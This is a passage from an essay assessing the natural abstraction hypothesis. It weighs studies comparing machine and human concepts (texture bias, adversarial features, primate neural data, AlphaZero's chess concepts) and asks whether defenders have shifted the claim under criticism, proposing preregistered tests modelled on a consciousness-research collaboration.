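More data won't necessarily remove the human influence. Satellite images and medical scans add many new kinds of subjects, but people designed the instruments and decided where to point them. An ordinary camera records roughly the light that human eyes can see.

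Both explanations predict that models will agree more as they improve. Better models could be finding more natural abstractions, or they could be absorbing human habits more completely from their shared data. Both could be true, since people may photograph dogs and write about them partly because dogs really are a distinct kind of thing. But the shared-data explanation also predicts that agreement will drop when models are trained on data that humans didn't select.

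Researchers could run a first test partly with existing models. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared include dozens that learned from other image collections, some of them synthetic. Researchers could match the models trained on synthetic images with equally capable ones trained on photographs, and check whether the two kinds agree with each other as well as the photograph models agree among themselves. If they do, shared photographs can't be the main cause of the agreement. The comparison might fail because models trained on synthetic images could be much less capable, which would leave too few good matches.

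A better test would use data that nobody selected. Researchers could scatter a few hundred recording stations at random points along a coast and leave them running for a year, some with cameras and others with sonar, microphones and weather instruments. One model would learn only from the cameras and another only from the other instruments, and neither would see captions. The researchers would then divide the agreement between these two models by the agreement between two camera models, as Koepke and colleagues did for images and text. If the result were near their 51–58%, human selection would have added little to the original finding. If it were near zero, the shared-data explanation would look much stronger, provided the instruments had recorded enough of the same events to make agreement possible.

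## Do differences between machine and human concepts count against it?

Researchers comparing AI models with people, rather than with one another, have found many mismatches. Defenders of the hypothesis often reply that the model wasn't yet good enough to have the right concept, a reply based on Chris Olah's curve.

### Olah's curve

The main written account of the curve is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who presents it as his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah had noticed that stronger image networks tended to have clearer concepts. For example, he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought interpretability might drop at that stage only because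 an unaided human was doing the interpreting, and that it could level off or keep rising if AI systems helped. In that case, people could still learn the machine's concepts, even though they didn't start out with them.

McDougall argued that a bump near human level supports the hypothesis. If he is right, a curve with no bump would weaken it. But he also used the dip before the bump, which he called the "valley of confused abstractions", to explain three awkward findings: texture bias, adversarial examples, and the fact that a single artificial neuron may respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs.

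Any of these explanations may be right. But the valley and the final drop together can explain away any mismatch, because one can always say that a weak model is still in the valley or that a strong one has moved beyond human concepts. The capability condition has the same weakness unless someone measures capability separately. The valley does predict that a mismatch caused by a model's weakness should shrink as models improve, and enough time has passed to check this for texture and adversarial examples.

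The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses Olah's curve but expects its shape to vary by concept. For perceptual concepts such as "dog" it expects no final drop, since there may be no better way to predict which animals people call dogs than to use the features people use. It considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. This nearly reverses Yudkowsky's graded prediction, in which "electron" is among the concepts a machine is most likely to share. The essay also notes that a model may acquire human concepts just by learning a human language, so a language model's agreement with people is weak evidence that the world imposes those concepts.

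### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's more than one million labelled photographs, did so 22% of the time.

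McDougall blamed the network's architecture and its training on still images. These networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters all over a picture, and Wentworth agreed that this should favour repeating patterns like texture. People evolved watching things move. An ancestor who studied the pattern of a tiger's fur and missed the large orange shape approaching would have been less likely to survive. McDougall therefore expected networks trained on video to be more likely to recognise shapes.

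Geirhos and colleagues had already done an experiment that suggests this explanation is incomplete. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained ResNet-50 on the results. The resulting network chose the shape 81% of the time, although it was still convolutional and was still trained only on static images. The original network apparently could have relied on shape, but texture was enough to classify the original photographs.

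Bigger models relied more on shape without being trained on repainted images. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model, ViT-22B, which is not convolutional and learned from about four billion still images. Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier by finding which label best explained a picture. Its shape bias was 99%, slightly higher than people's.

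| System | Chose shape over texture |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 99% |

The defenders were right about the direction of change. If networks a hundred times larger had still chosen shape only 22% of the time, it would have become hard to believe that networks were just "not capable enough yet". The defenders were less right about the cause, since ViT-22B and Imagen came close to the human preference for shape, or matched it, after training on still images. Video may help too. Nikhil Parthasarathy and colleagues (2023), in *Self-supervised Video Pretraining Yields Robust and More Human-Aligned Visual Representations*, found that a network pretrained on video agreed with human judgements better than models trained specifically to do so. That fits McDougall's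 prediction, but it doesn't show that video is necessary.

The shape score also measures only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved a model's score from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question. A model that relies more on shape when the question is reworded must already represent shape. So a network with a low score may have the abstraction but give it little weight.

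### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked whether the alterations exploit a malfunction or something real in the pictures.

In one experiment, researchers took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one, almost invisibly, until a network assigned it to another class chosen at random. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a person would see frogs labelled "ship" and dogs labelled "truck". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, they always relabelled each class as the next one along, so learning from what a person could see in the training pictures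 would lead to wrong answers. The network still got 44% right.

So the faint patterns are real regularities in ordinary photographs. Networks with different architectures pick up similar patterns, which is why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. A sceptic can read this as convergence without human-compatibility, since the networks learn similar features that mean nothing to people.

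McDougall also put these features in the valley, but he blamed the data more than the network. In his account, a network's boundary between two classes lies too close to one of them, in a direction that people would ignore. Training on adversarial examples moves the boundary to a more natural place. He conceded that more data of the same kind might not fix the problem.

The mathematics of natural latents doesn't obviously support his view. Two classes of image might differ only in a faint pattern that shifts each pixel up or down by a tenth of the standard deviation of that pixel's random noise. One pixel identifies the class 54% of the time. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, a patch of *n* pixels gives the wrong answer with probability Φ(−0.1√*n*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For 1,000 pixels, this is about one in 1,300. A large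 enough patch therefore reveals the class, and once the class is known, no patch gives any further information about another. The class is an excellent natural latent, although a person would see only noise. An attacker could reverse the pattern by shifting each pixel by a fifth of a standard deviation.

If real adversarial features resemble this one, some natural abstractions are invisible to people, which contradicts Wentworth's 2021 wording but not claim 1d.

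Later work has made the features look less fundamental. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and contain no useful features, which suggests that at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li and colleagues (2023) tested the fragile features on networks that learn by comparing pictures, filling in missing patches or removing noise instead of predicting labels. The fragile features were of little use to these networks, but features that survive small alterations were useful across all these methods. Li and colleagues concluded that the fragile features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of training. This helps defenders of the hypothesis, because an abstraction that is useful for only one kind of training is a poor candidate for a natural one.

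The patterns also influence people slightly. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance would predict.

Yet the mismatch has persisted as networks have improved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Perception Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) noted that the best networks correctly classify nearly 100% of ordinary pictures in the ten-class collection. Their own best network, trained to resist attacks, got 74% right under attack. They estimated that people would get about 90%, because some attacks change what the picture shows. At least on this task, weakness at recognising objects can't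 explain the mismatch, since the best networks make almost no mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### More accurate and less like a primate

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) gives direct evidence that a curve like Olah's can turn down. It compared image networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects, and measured how well a weighted sum of a network's units could predict each neuron's response to new pictures. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons better, and the best of these explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond 70%, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

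A second set of recordings gave a similar result. Of the several hundred networks in that comparison, 111 classified objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

Linsley and colleagues also used a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these human maps with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the maps much less well, because they had begun to rely on background textures, overall image statistics and even labels in the photographs.

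This looks much like the rise and fall that Olah expected, but the turn came earlier than he predicted. He put it at around human-level performance. If the monkey data are a fair guide, networks matched primates best at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet, which they passed years before they rivalled people at the task.

A defender can answer that networks tuned to ImageNet learn whatever raises their ImageNet score. A watermark may well predict the label in that dataset, but it won't help a network recognise a dog elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat ImageNet accuracy as a measure of general capability, provided that the defender doesn't treat it as one when the results are favourable. For example, it would be hard to justify attributing ViT-22B's preference for shape to its capability while attributing EVA-02's difference from monkeys to its learning whatever raises its score.

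The two results are compatible. A network can rely more on a cat's outline than on its fur and still rely on the sofa behind it. The shape test can't detect this reliance on the background because it only compares the influence of two properties of the object.

When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks also matched the monkeys' neurons better. Such networks can therefore use human-like features, but ordinary training wasn't leading them to do so. The team suspects that static images are partly to blame and proposes training on realistic, moving scenes at a much larger scale. Earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results. McDougall made nearly the same suggestion about texture, so defenders of the hypothesis have an obvious opportunity to predict what large networks trained this way will show. If the match to primates still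 falls as those networks improve at a wide range of tasks, defenders can no longer blame static images.

### Odd ones out and typical birds

Comparisons with language models are more favourable to the hypothesis, at least when researchers ask the models for judgements. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a psychology task that involves picking the odd one out of three objects, such as an almond, a satellite and a walnut, drawn from a set of 1,854. They collected about 4.7 million answers from GPT-3.5, which received names and descriptions, and as many from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received pictures. They already had a similar number from people.

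They then gave each object *i* a list of weights *x*ᵢ, one for each of 66 dimensions. In the model they fitted, the probability that *A* and *B* belong together and *C* is the odd one out is

exp(*x*<sub>A</sub>·*x*<sub>B</sub>) / [exp(*x*<sub>A</sub>·*x*<sub>B</sub>) + exp(*x*<sub>A</sub>·*x*<sub>C</sub>) + exp(*x*<sub>B</sub>·*x*<sub>C</sub>)]

where the dot means multiplying the weights dimension by dimension and adding up the results. No weight may be negative, and the fitting procedure pushes most of them towards zero. These restrictions matter for discreteness. Rotating the weights would usually make some of them negative, so the method settles on particular dimensions, whereas the scores that Park and Huh and colleagues used can't tell one set of axes from another.

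Most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". In the multimodal model, 42 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 31 in the language model. Many dimensions matched one to one, but others split or merged, which fits less well with the idea of a single correct list. The human dimension for fluids became two in the multimodal model, one for containers and one for fluids, while "animal-related" and "disgusting" combined into something like "insect-related". Neither model had a dimension for red or black, though people did.

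A correlation of 0.4 is also a lenient threshold, since two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16% of their variation. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for the models partly to match the number found for people. Both models were early ones, trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

The missing colours look like a gap in experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in a larger comparison of about 4,442 concepts. The models matched people well on features such as emotion and much less well on those tied to the senses or to movement. According to the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and the gains were associated with its additional training on images. This supports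 the defenders' explanation that the differences come from missing data, which predicts that adding such data should reduce them.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked at the models' internal embeddings and found much less agreement. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, but no closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, because the method requires access to the embeddings.

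When a standard clustering program grouped the items by their embeddings, the groups resembled the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made little difference: BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The embeddings matched human ratings of typicality less well. If a model and people have the same concept of a bird, the closeness of words like "robin" to "bird" in the model's embeddings should follow those ratings, but for most models the correlation was below 0.2.

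This is a problem for how defenders usually explain fuzzy concepts. McDougall compared a concept to a cluster of points, which can be described precisely by its centre and spread even though it has no sharp boundary. If machines and people shared the cluster and not just a rough boundary, they should largely agree about which birds are near the centre.

How serious this is depends on whether closeness to the word "bird" measures typicality well. Putting the words in context didn't help, because the layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well than the input layer did. Asking a model questions may work better than measuring distances between its embeddings, and Du and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 objects. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, answers to the odd-one-out question correlated with human similarity judgements at 0.70, and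 embeddings at 0.42. But for Llama 3.1 the figures were 0.51 and 0.49, so the choice of method doesn't fully explain the mismatch with human judgements. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also supports the defenders. It derived representations from models while they inferred concepts from context, and found that these converged on a shared structure that predicts human judgements and aligns with brain activity.

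A sceptic can reply that a model's answers, like the anthropologist's predictions, may reflect information about people rather than the concepts the model itself uses. The embeddings are more direct evidence of the model's own concepts, though a single distance between two words is a crude measure of them.

Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. If true, this would count against human-compatibility, which says that human concepts *are* the world's short summaries. Their measure adds two quantities:

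*I*(*X*;*C*) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

The first term is how many bits an item's category *C* gives you about which item *X* it is. For example, if 16 items form four equal categories, the category supplies two of the four bits needed to identify an item. The second term measures how spread out the categories are. Lower totals are better, and the models' groupings had lower totals than the human ones at every number of groups tested.

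However, the comparison seems biased against human categories. It measures distances in an embedding space that people don't use, and the clustering program works by making those same distances small. A measure of how well each set of categories predicts facts about the items, such as what they eat or whether they burn, would be much closer to the hypothesis's claim.

### Teaching grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so shared data can't explain any concepts it has in common with people, apart from those contained in the rules. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that fairly simple translators could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This is some of the cleanest evidence for human-compatibility, but it covers only one board game.

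Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They searched its internal representations for directions that distinguish one kind of play from another, then kept only the concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that were new compared with human games.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%, with the average rising from 24% to about 47%.

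Wentworth had predicted something close to this in his comment on McDougall's post. He wrote that even when AI systems use concepts unfamiliar to humans, the concepts will still be of a kind that humans can use, at least until the hardware becomes so large that an abstraction no longer fits in a human brain. The result also supports claim 1c, that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions. It goes against the idea that people already have them all, since some of the world's best players, with centuries of chess theory behind them, did badly on puzzles about concepts that the machine had found by itself.

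The study tested only four grandmasters, and they might have improved after studying any strong moves in similar positions. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves without a common concept behind them would help to separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of studying strong moves. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another machine could learn from examples, which excluded AlphaZero's most private ones. The experiment therefore shows that humans can learn some machine concepts, but not what proportion of them.

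If the grandmasters had not improved, defenders could have replied that the lessons were short, that the examples may have been badly chosen, or that the extracted direction may not have been a concept at all. The teachability filter would have weakened the last two replies, since another machine had already learned the concept from examples. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would have been a concept that a modest network learns from a few dozen positions but that grandmasters still can't use after months of practice. Wentworth's exception for abstractions too large for a brain wouldn't cover that case, because a concept that fits in a modest network is unlikely to be too large for a grandmaster's brain.

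## Does the hypothesis change its meaning when challenged?

Before anyone taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, Wentworth predicted that people would be able to use unfamiliar machine concepts, so he can't have fitted the prediction to the result. But critics say defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis more often decide what it means after hearing an objection.

### The charge

Harwood made this complaint in November 2024, in the comments on his own essay. In conversations and online, he would say that lots of systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions. A defender would agree that this was obvious, then move on to another feature of the hypothesis without treating the lack of convergence as evidence against it. This confused him because most statements of the hypothesis mention convergence, and he quoted three that do. He suggested that everyone stop using the name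 and instead discuss what they think is true about the world.

One exchange under the essay shows what he meant. A commenter told Harwood that the convergence claim was less important than the mathematics of redundant information. Harwood asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. The commenter replied that it would count against it if different AI systems didn't converge in how they represent reality, but added that the hypothesis isn't fully true or false, holds under some restricted set of assumptions, and is more a useful frame than something to bet one's life on. Over two comments, the commenter went from treating convergence as a side issue to making it the deciding test, and then described the hypothesis in a way that no test could settle.

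Other commenters defended a version that hardly anyone would deny, which is that at least some natural abstractions exist. One thought it "deeply silly" to say that there are none, and offered the counting numbers, "underwater" and "bigger" as examples. Another was pleased that an existence claim needs only one example. They are right about this version, but researchers who hope to find human values inside an AI system need a much stronger one.

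Chan, Lang and Jenner think part of the problem is imprecision. In *Natural Abstractions*, they write that people sometimes conflate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions with the claim that redundant information describes those abstractions. A single counterexample can refute a precise claim, but if a claim has many slightly different interpretations, a critic has to refute each of them. The natural abstraction hypothesis has 54 possible readings even if they differ only in number, minds, likeness and discreteness.

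The three also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical, and in April, September and December 2021 he seemed optimistic about running tests soon. By March 2023 nobody had run a major one. Jenner later reviewed the critique and stood by it. He recalled that he and Wentworth hardly seemed to disagree when they discussed details, but he still found Wentworth's writing about the project wildly more optimistic than his own view.

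Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was harsher in a review that same month. He wrote that he shared Wentworth's hope and had developed it independently years earlier, but that he found the technical ideas oversold whenever he looked closely. One of Wentworth's theorems was supposed to help explain concepts such as "window". Roughly, the concept would be whatever you could still infer about a forgotten window from all the other windows, such as its likely width or tint. But the theorem covered only infinite collections of variables, and Soares built an example in which the results for larger and larger finite collections did not approach the result for the infinite one. He considered this flaw fatal because there are only finitely many windows, though he thought someone could probably repair the theorem.

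### What changed, and when

Wentworth can answer only for his own claims, so the table follows those.

| Date | Wording or change | Effect on what the claim forbids |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | A wide variety of minds learn roughly the same far-away summaries, which are "exactly" the things people recognise | Forbids a lot, including natural abstractions that no human uses |
| March 2023 | Wentworth withdraws "basically proven" and accepts that the theorems don't cover finite distances | No change |
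| March 2023 | He mostly agrees with a breakdown in which minds learn subsets of one discrete set | Less about single missing concepts, more about in-between ones |
| November 2024 | Minds need to share only an environment, but they must be fairly capable | Less about simple minds, more about capable ones |
| 2025 | A theorem guarantees translation between minds that meet certain conditions | Nothing, until someone says where the conditions hold |

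In the first of the 2023 changes, Wentworth gave up a claim about how much he had proved. The claim he had been trying to prove stayed the same, and the same simulations would refute it. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that a proof he had mentioned in 2022 didn't work. It was meant to show that natural abstractions lead to a particularly simple family of probability distributions, and he now thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. He volunteered this, which suggests he wasn't determined to protect the theory.

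The hypothesis did change in 2024, but Wentworth chose a version that is easier to refute than the one Harwood had offered. Harwood's version predicts convergence only among similar minds in similar environments, which would have given defenders an easy way out. Wentworth kept only the condition that the environments be similar. A highly capable mind with odd goals and equally odd abstractions would therefore count against Wentworth's version but not Harwood's.

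In return, Wentworth exempted minds that aren't very capable from the hypothesis. The dates suggest he didn't invent this condition to deal with Harwood's examples. The breakdown of March 2023, about twenty months before Harwood's essay, already included the claims that minds may learn different subsets of the natural abstractions and that *general-purpose* minds can learn them all. But nobody specified a level of capability in either year, so defenders of the hypothesis could stretch the condition to cover any new counterexample.

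The 2025 theorem largely resolves Soares's complaint about infinity, because it holds for as few as two parts of the world and bounds the error. It doesn't fully resolve Chan, Lang and Jenner's complaint that the mathematics leaves out how minds encode information, since a translation can exist but take too much computation to be practical.

### Motte and bailey

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a pattern of argument after a kind of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land protected only by a ditch, and the motte was a dank stone tower on a mound where the defenders could wait out a serious attack. In a *motte-and-bailey doctrine*, the bailey is a desirable claim that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dull one that is easy to defend. Supporters assert the desirable claim until someone challenges it, retreat to the dull one, and return to the first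 when the critic has gone.

For natural abstractions, the bailey would be the claim that powerful AI systems will think in concepts that people share and can find. One possible motte is that some abstractions are widely shared. Another, which Harwood describes, is that the universe has an objective set of good abstractions, whether or not minds use them. He points out that general relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, but an agent could be uninterested in gravity or need only Newton's theory. He thinks much of the technical work on natural abstractions supports only this more modest claim about the universe.

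The natural defence is that different people hold different versions of the hypothesis, which does not in itself make anyone evasive. At least four versions appear in the comments on Harwood's essay. Wentworth's is about capable minds and a discrete set of abstractions. Another is about systems that optimise something. A third is that people understand each other more because they share an environment than because they resemble each other. The fourth is only that natural abstractions exist.

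Shackel considered this defence in a later post on the blog Practical Ethics and rejected it. He agreed that you can't accuse two people of one fallacy, since a fallacy has to occur within a single argument. But he argued that some adherents of a doctrine can advance the exciting claims while protected by others who defend the safe ones.

This is a good argument against sharing a name, and it supports Harwood's suggestion to drop the name, but it doesn't show that any one person changes the claim when challenged. For Wentworth, a critic would need examples of him retreating under pressure and later returning to the claim he abandoned. He withdrew "basically proven" and didn't return to it. His 2025 update says only that information has to be approximately conserved to travel far. When Harwood pressed him about goals and senses, he chose the position that was more open to challenge, and Harwood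 wrote that this reply cleared up a lot.

Shackel also says that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it, which goes too far. If AI systems do turn out to share human concepts, it won't matter that some people argued badly for the hypothesis.

### Excuses and their price

Publicly narrowing a claim is a normal part of science. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos in accepting that every research programme has assumptions that protect its core claims. An assumption becomes a problem when it does nothing else. Boudry notes that most failed theories "die the death of a thousand excuses" rather than being refuted by a single experiment.

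Boudry distinguishes two ways of protecting a belief system from criticism. An *immunising strategy* is an argument from outside the system, while an *epistemic defence mechanism* is part of the system's own structure. The capability condition would be a defence mechanism if nobody measured capability, because any mind that failed to converge could then count as too weak.

Wentworth's 2023 reply about the missing experiments is closer to an immunising strategy. He wrote that academic incentives push people to make their work more defensible than is good for finding the truth, and that he was trying to get the right answers quickly. He had run some simple checks on small networks the previous summer, and said he had "lots of (not necessarily externally-legible) bits of evidence" for a rough version of the hypothesis. This may be a sensible way to do research, and Jenner agreed with much of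 it. But other people can't weigh evidence they can't see, so it should affect only Wentworth's confidence.

Whether a claim is testable can depend on which excuses are allowed. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, gives the example of the belief that the universe is only a few thousand years old. Combined with standard physics, this belief conflicts with the light arriving from stars more than a few thousand light years away. Some creationists reply that the light was created in transit, which abandons standard physics and makes their belief untestable. Lutz therefore wants the extra assumptions in a test to have good independent support. The excuse that a network was too weak to learn a concept meets this standard if the network also did badly on unrelated tasks, but not if the missing concept is the only sign of weakness.

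In a discussion of intelligent design, Boudry adds that supporters may make assumptions about the designer, as long as these unify many observations and aren't tailored to each one. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, a single capability threshold that explained every failure to converge would meet this requirement. Blaming narrow goals for one failure, still images for the next and a bad translator for the third would be acceptable only if each explanation also led to its own predictions.

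Defenders who would completely excuse a failed prediction also should not count a successful one as support. Lutz shows that if a theory makes one observation more likely, it must make some other observation less likely. Suppose a defender gives the hypothesis a probability of 50%. They think an AI system has a 90% chance of containing a certain human concept if the hypothesis is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. Finding the concept should raise their confidence to about 64%, and not finding it should lower their confidence to about 17%.

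The AlphaZero network that learned chess can't play any other game, so it is far from "fairly general". If a defender dismisses the texture bias of early image networks because those networks were too narrow, they can't count AlphaZero's human chess concepts as evidence for the hypothesis unless they had already said that even narrow systems would learn those particular concepts.

### New predictions that succeed

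Lakatos proposed a test for whether changing a theory improves it or merely rescues it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his approach as a radical revision of Karl Popper's rule for separating science from non-science, which says that observations must be able to refute a scientific theory. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos asks more of a theory that replaces another. It has to predict things that the old one didn't, and some of those predictions have to come true.

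The capability condition does lead to a new prediction, that minds with different goals will become more alike as they become more capable. Park's city models gave it only modest support in 2026. Park varied the breadth of training, which is only a rough substitute for capability, and Wentworth hadn't said how large the effect should be. Agreement between language and vision models also once seemed to rise with ability, but newer models mostly haven't followed that trend.

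Discreteness adds the most content, because it rules out a continuum of mixtures that the bare claim of convergence allows. Few tests so far could have counted against it, since the most popular similarity scores give the same result for mixtures as for separate variables. The work on natural latents specifies precisely what to look for, but nobody has used it to predict something surprising about a trained network and then found it. The changes since 2023 have therefore given the hypothesis more content, which is one of Lakatos's two requirements, but there has been much less progress on the other, that some of the new predictions be confirmed.

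Wentworth's prediction about unfamiliar machine concepts passes both parts of the test, since the grandmasters improved. But their improvement supports the claim that people can learn machine concepts, which is weaker than the claim that people and machines arrive at the same concepts independently.

### The sceptics' versions

Sceptics also advance bold claims and defend weaker ones when challenged. Yudkowsky's graded prediction in 2024 is much milder than his 2022 description of AI as utterly alien. One of Harwood's commenters described the earlier statement as an apparent rejection of the hypothesis and the later one as a partial endorsement.

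By Lakatos's standard, this change is an improvement if the newer view replaces the older one. The newer view drops a sweeping claim and predicts a pattern that researchers could look for, though nobody has tested it yet. Sceptics would be using a motte-and-bailey if they cited an AI system's odd notion of "easy to understand" as evidence and then kept warning about minds that are alien throughout. The strong denial, that almost no powerful AI system will have roughly the human concepts, also needs evidence about ordinary concepts.

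Harwood's own position is flexible in a different way, because he attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the minds themselves and says he uses the word "similar" loosely. Any two minds have something in common. If an octopus and a drone both learned to track the speed of a current, he could attribute this to their limited memory or their need to avoid rocks. To make his view testable, he would have to state which similarities matter and how much convergence should remain without them. He has done part of this by describing pairs of systems that differ in only one respect.

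Koepke and colleagues also objected that representations of images and text agreed far less than identical representations would. This is a fair objection to the claim that the representations are identical, but it does not count against the weaker claim that minds share a few coarse abstractions. Sceptics and defenders should both say which version of the hypothesis they mean.

Defenders sometimes respond to such attacks by saying the critic has attributed an absurd view to them. Shackel regards this as another way to retreat to the motte, but sometimes the defender is right. The only way to tell is to look at what the defender wrote before the attack.

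### What to agree on in advance

Both sides would have less room to manoeuvre if they settled six things before an experiment. Each has already caused trouble.

| To settle beforehand | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Which systems count | Harwood described his pixel-game players first and learned afterwards that they were too simple |
| How to measure capability | High ImageNet accuracy can pass for general skill when networks prefer shape, and for narrow tuning when they stop resembling monkeys |
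| How to measure similarity | Huh and colleagues changed their measure after the usual one showed only a weak trend |
| The score to expect by chance | Gröger and colleagues' correction cut one correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 |
| The threshold for success | Huh and colleagues couldn't say whether 0.16 out of 1 was strong agreement with noise or poor agreement |
| Which excuses are allowed | "Too weak" and "beyond human level" together cover any mismatch on Olah's curve |

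Even honest researchers can mislead themselves if they leave these six choices open. If each has two reasonable options, there are 64 ways to analyse one experiment. If the hypothesis is false and each analysis has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The true figure would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still far above 5%. The same problem applies to a sceptic who searches the 64 analyses for a failure.

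Researchers can't list every excuse in advance, but they can check the likely ones before they look at the main result. For example, a failure might be blamed on poor sensors or a faulty translator. Researchers can check the sensors by showing that a simple program recovers the concept from their data, and they can test the translator on a network whose concepts they already know. Anyone who accepts these checks gives up the matching excuses. Sceptics would have to do the same with their reasons for discounting a success, such as shared training data or a translator so powerful that it finds concepts everywhere.

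The agreement also has to specify which concepts are being tested. One of Harwood's commenters noted that the metre isn't a natural abstraction, because other cultures used yards, cubits and stadia, but that distance is, which seems right. But if defenders can replace any concept that fails with a more general one that passes, no list of concepts will ever do badly.

### A precedent from consciousness research

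Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness have tried this kind of agreement. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. *Integrated information theory* ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Both camps worked with researchers committed to neither theory to agree on experiments and on what each theory predicted, and the team registered the predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

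The team showed pictures of faces, objects and letters to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three different methods. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the team didn't find this. Some of each theory's predictions were also correct. For example, integrated information theorists were right that activity in parts of the visual cortex would last about as long as the picture.

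The agreement made it hard for either camp to claim that it had expected these results. It also exposed failures on both sides, which rarely happens when researchers test only their rivals' theories. But it didn't settle which theory is right, and neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could point out that electrodes inside the brain cover only a few areas, so they might have missed synchrony.

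A larger dispute was over whether the predictions followed from the theories. After the team presented its first results in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised how the team had carried out the experiments, but argued that the predictions tested came from certain theorists and had no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. If they are right, the results provide little evidence for or against the theory.

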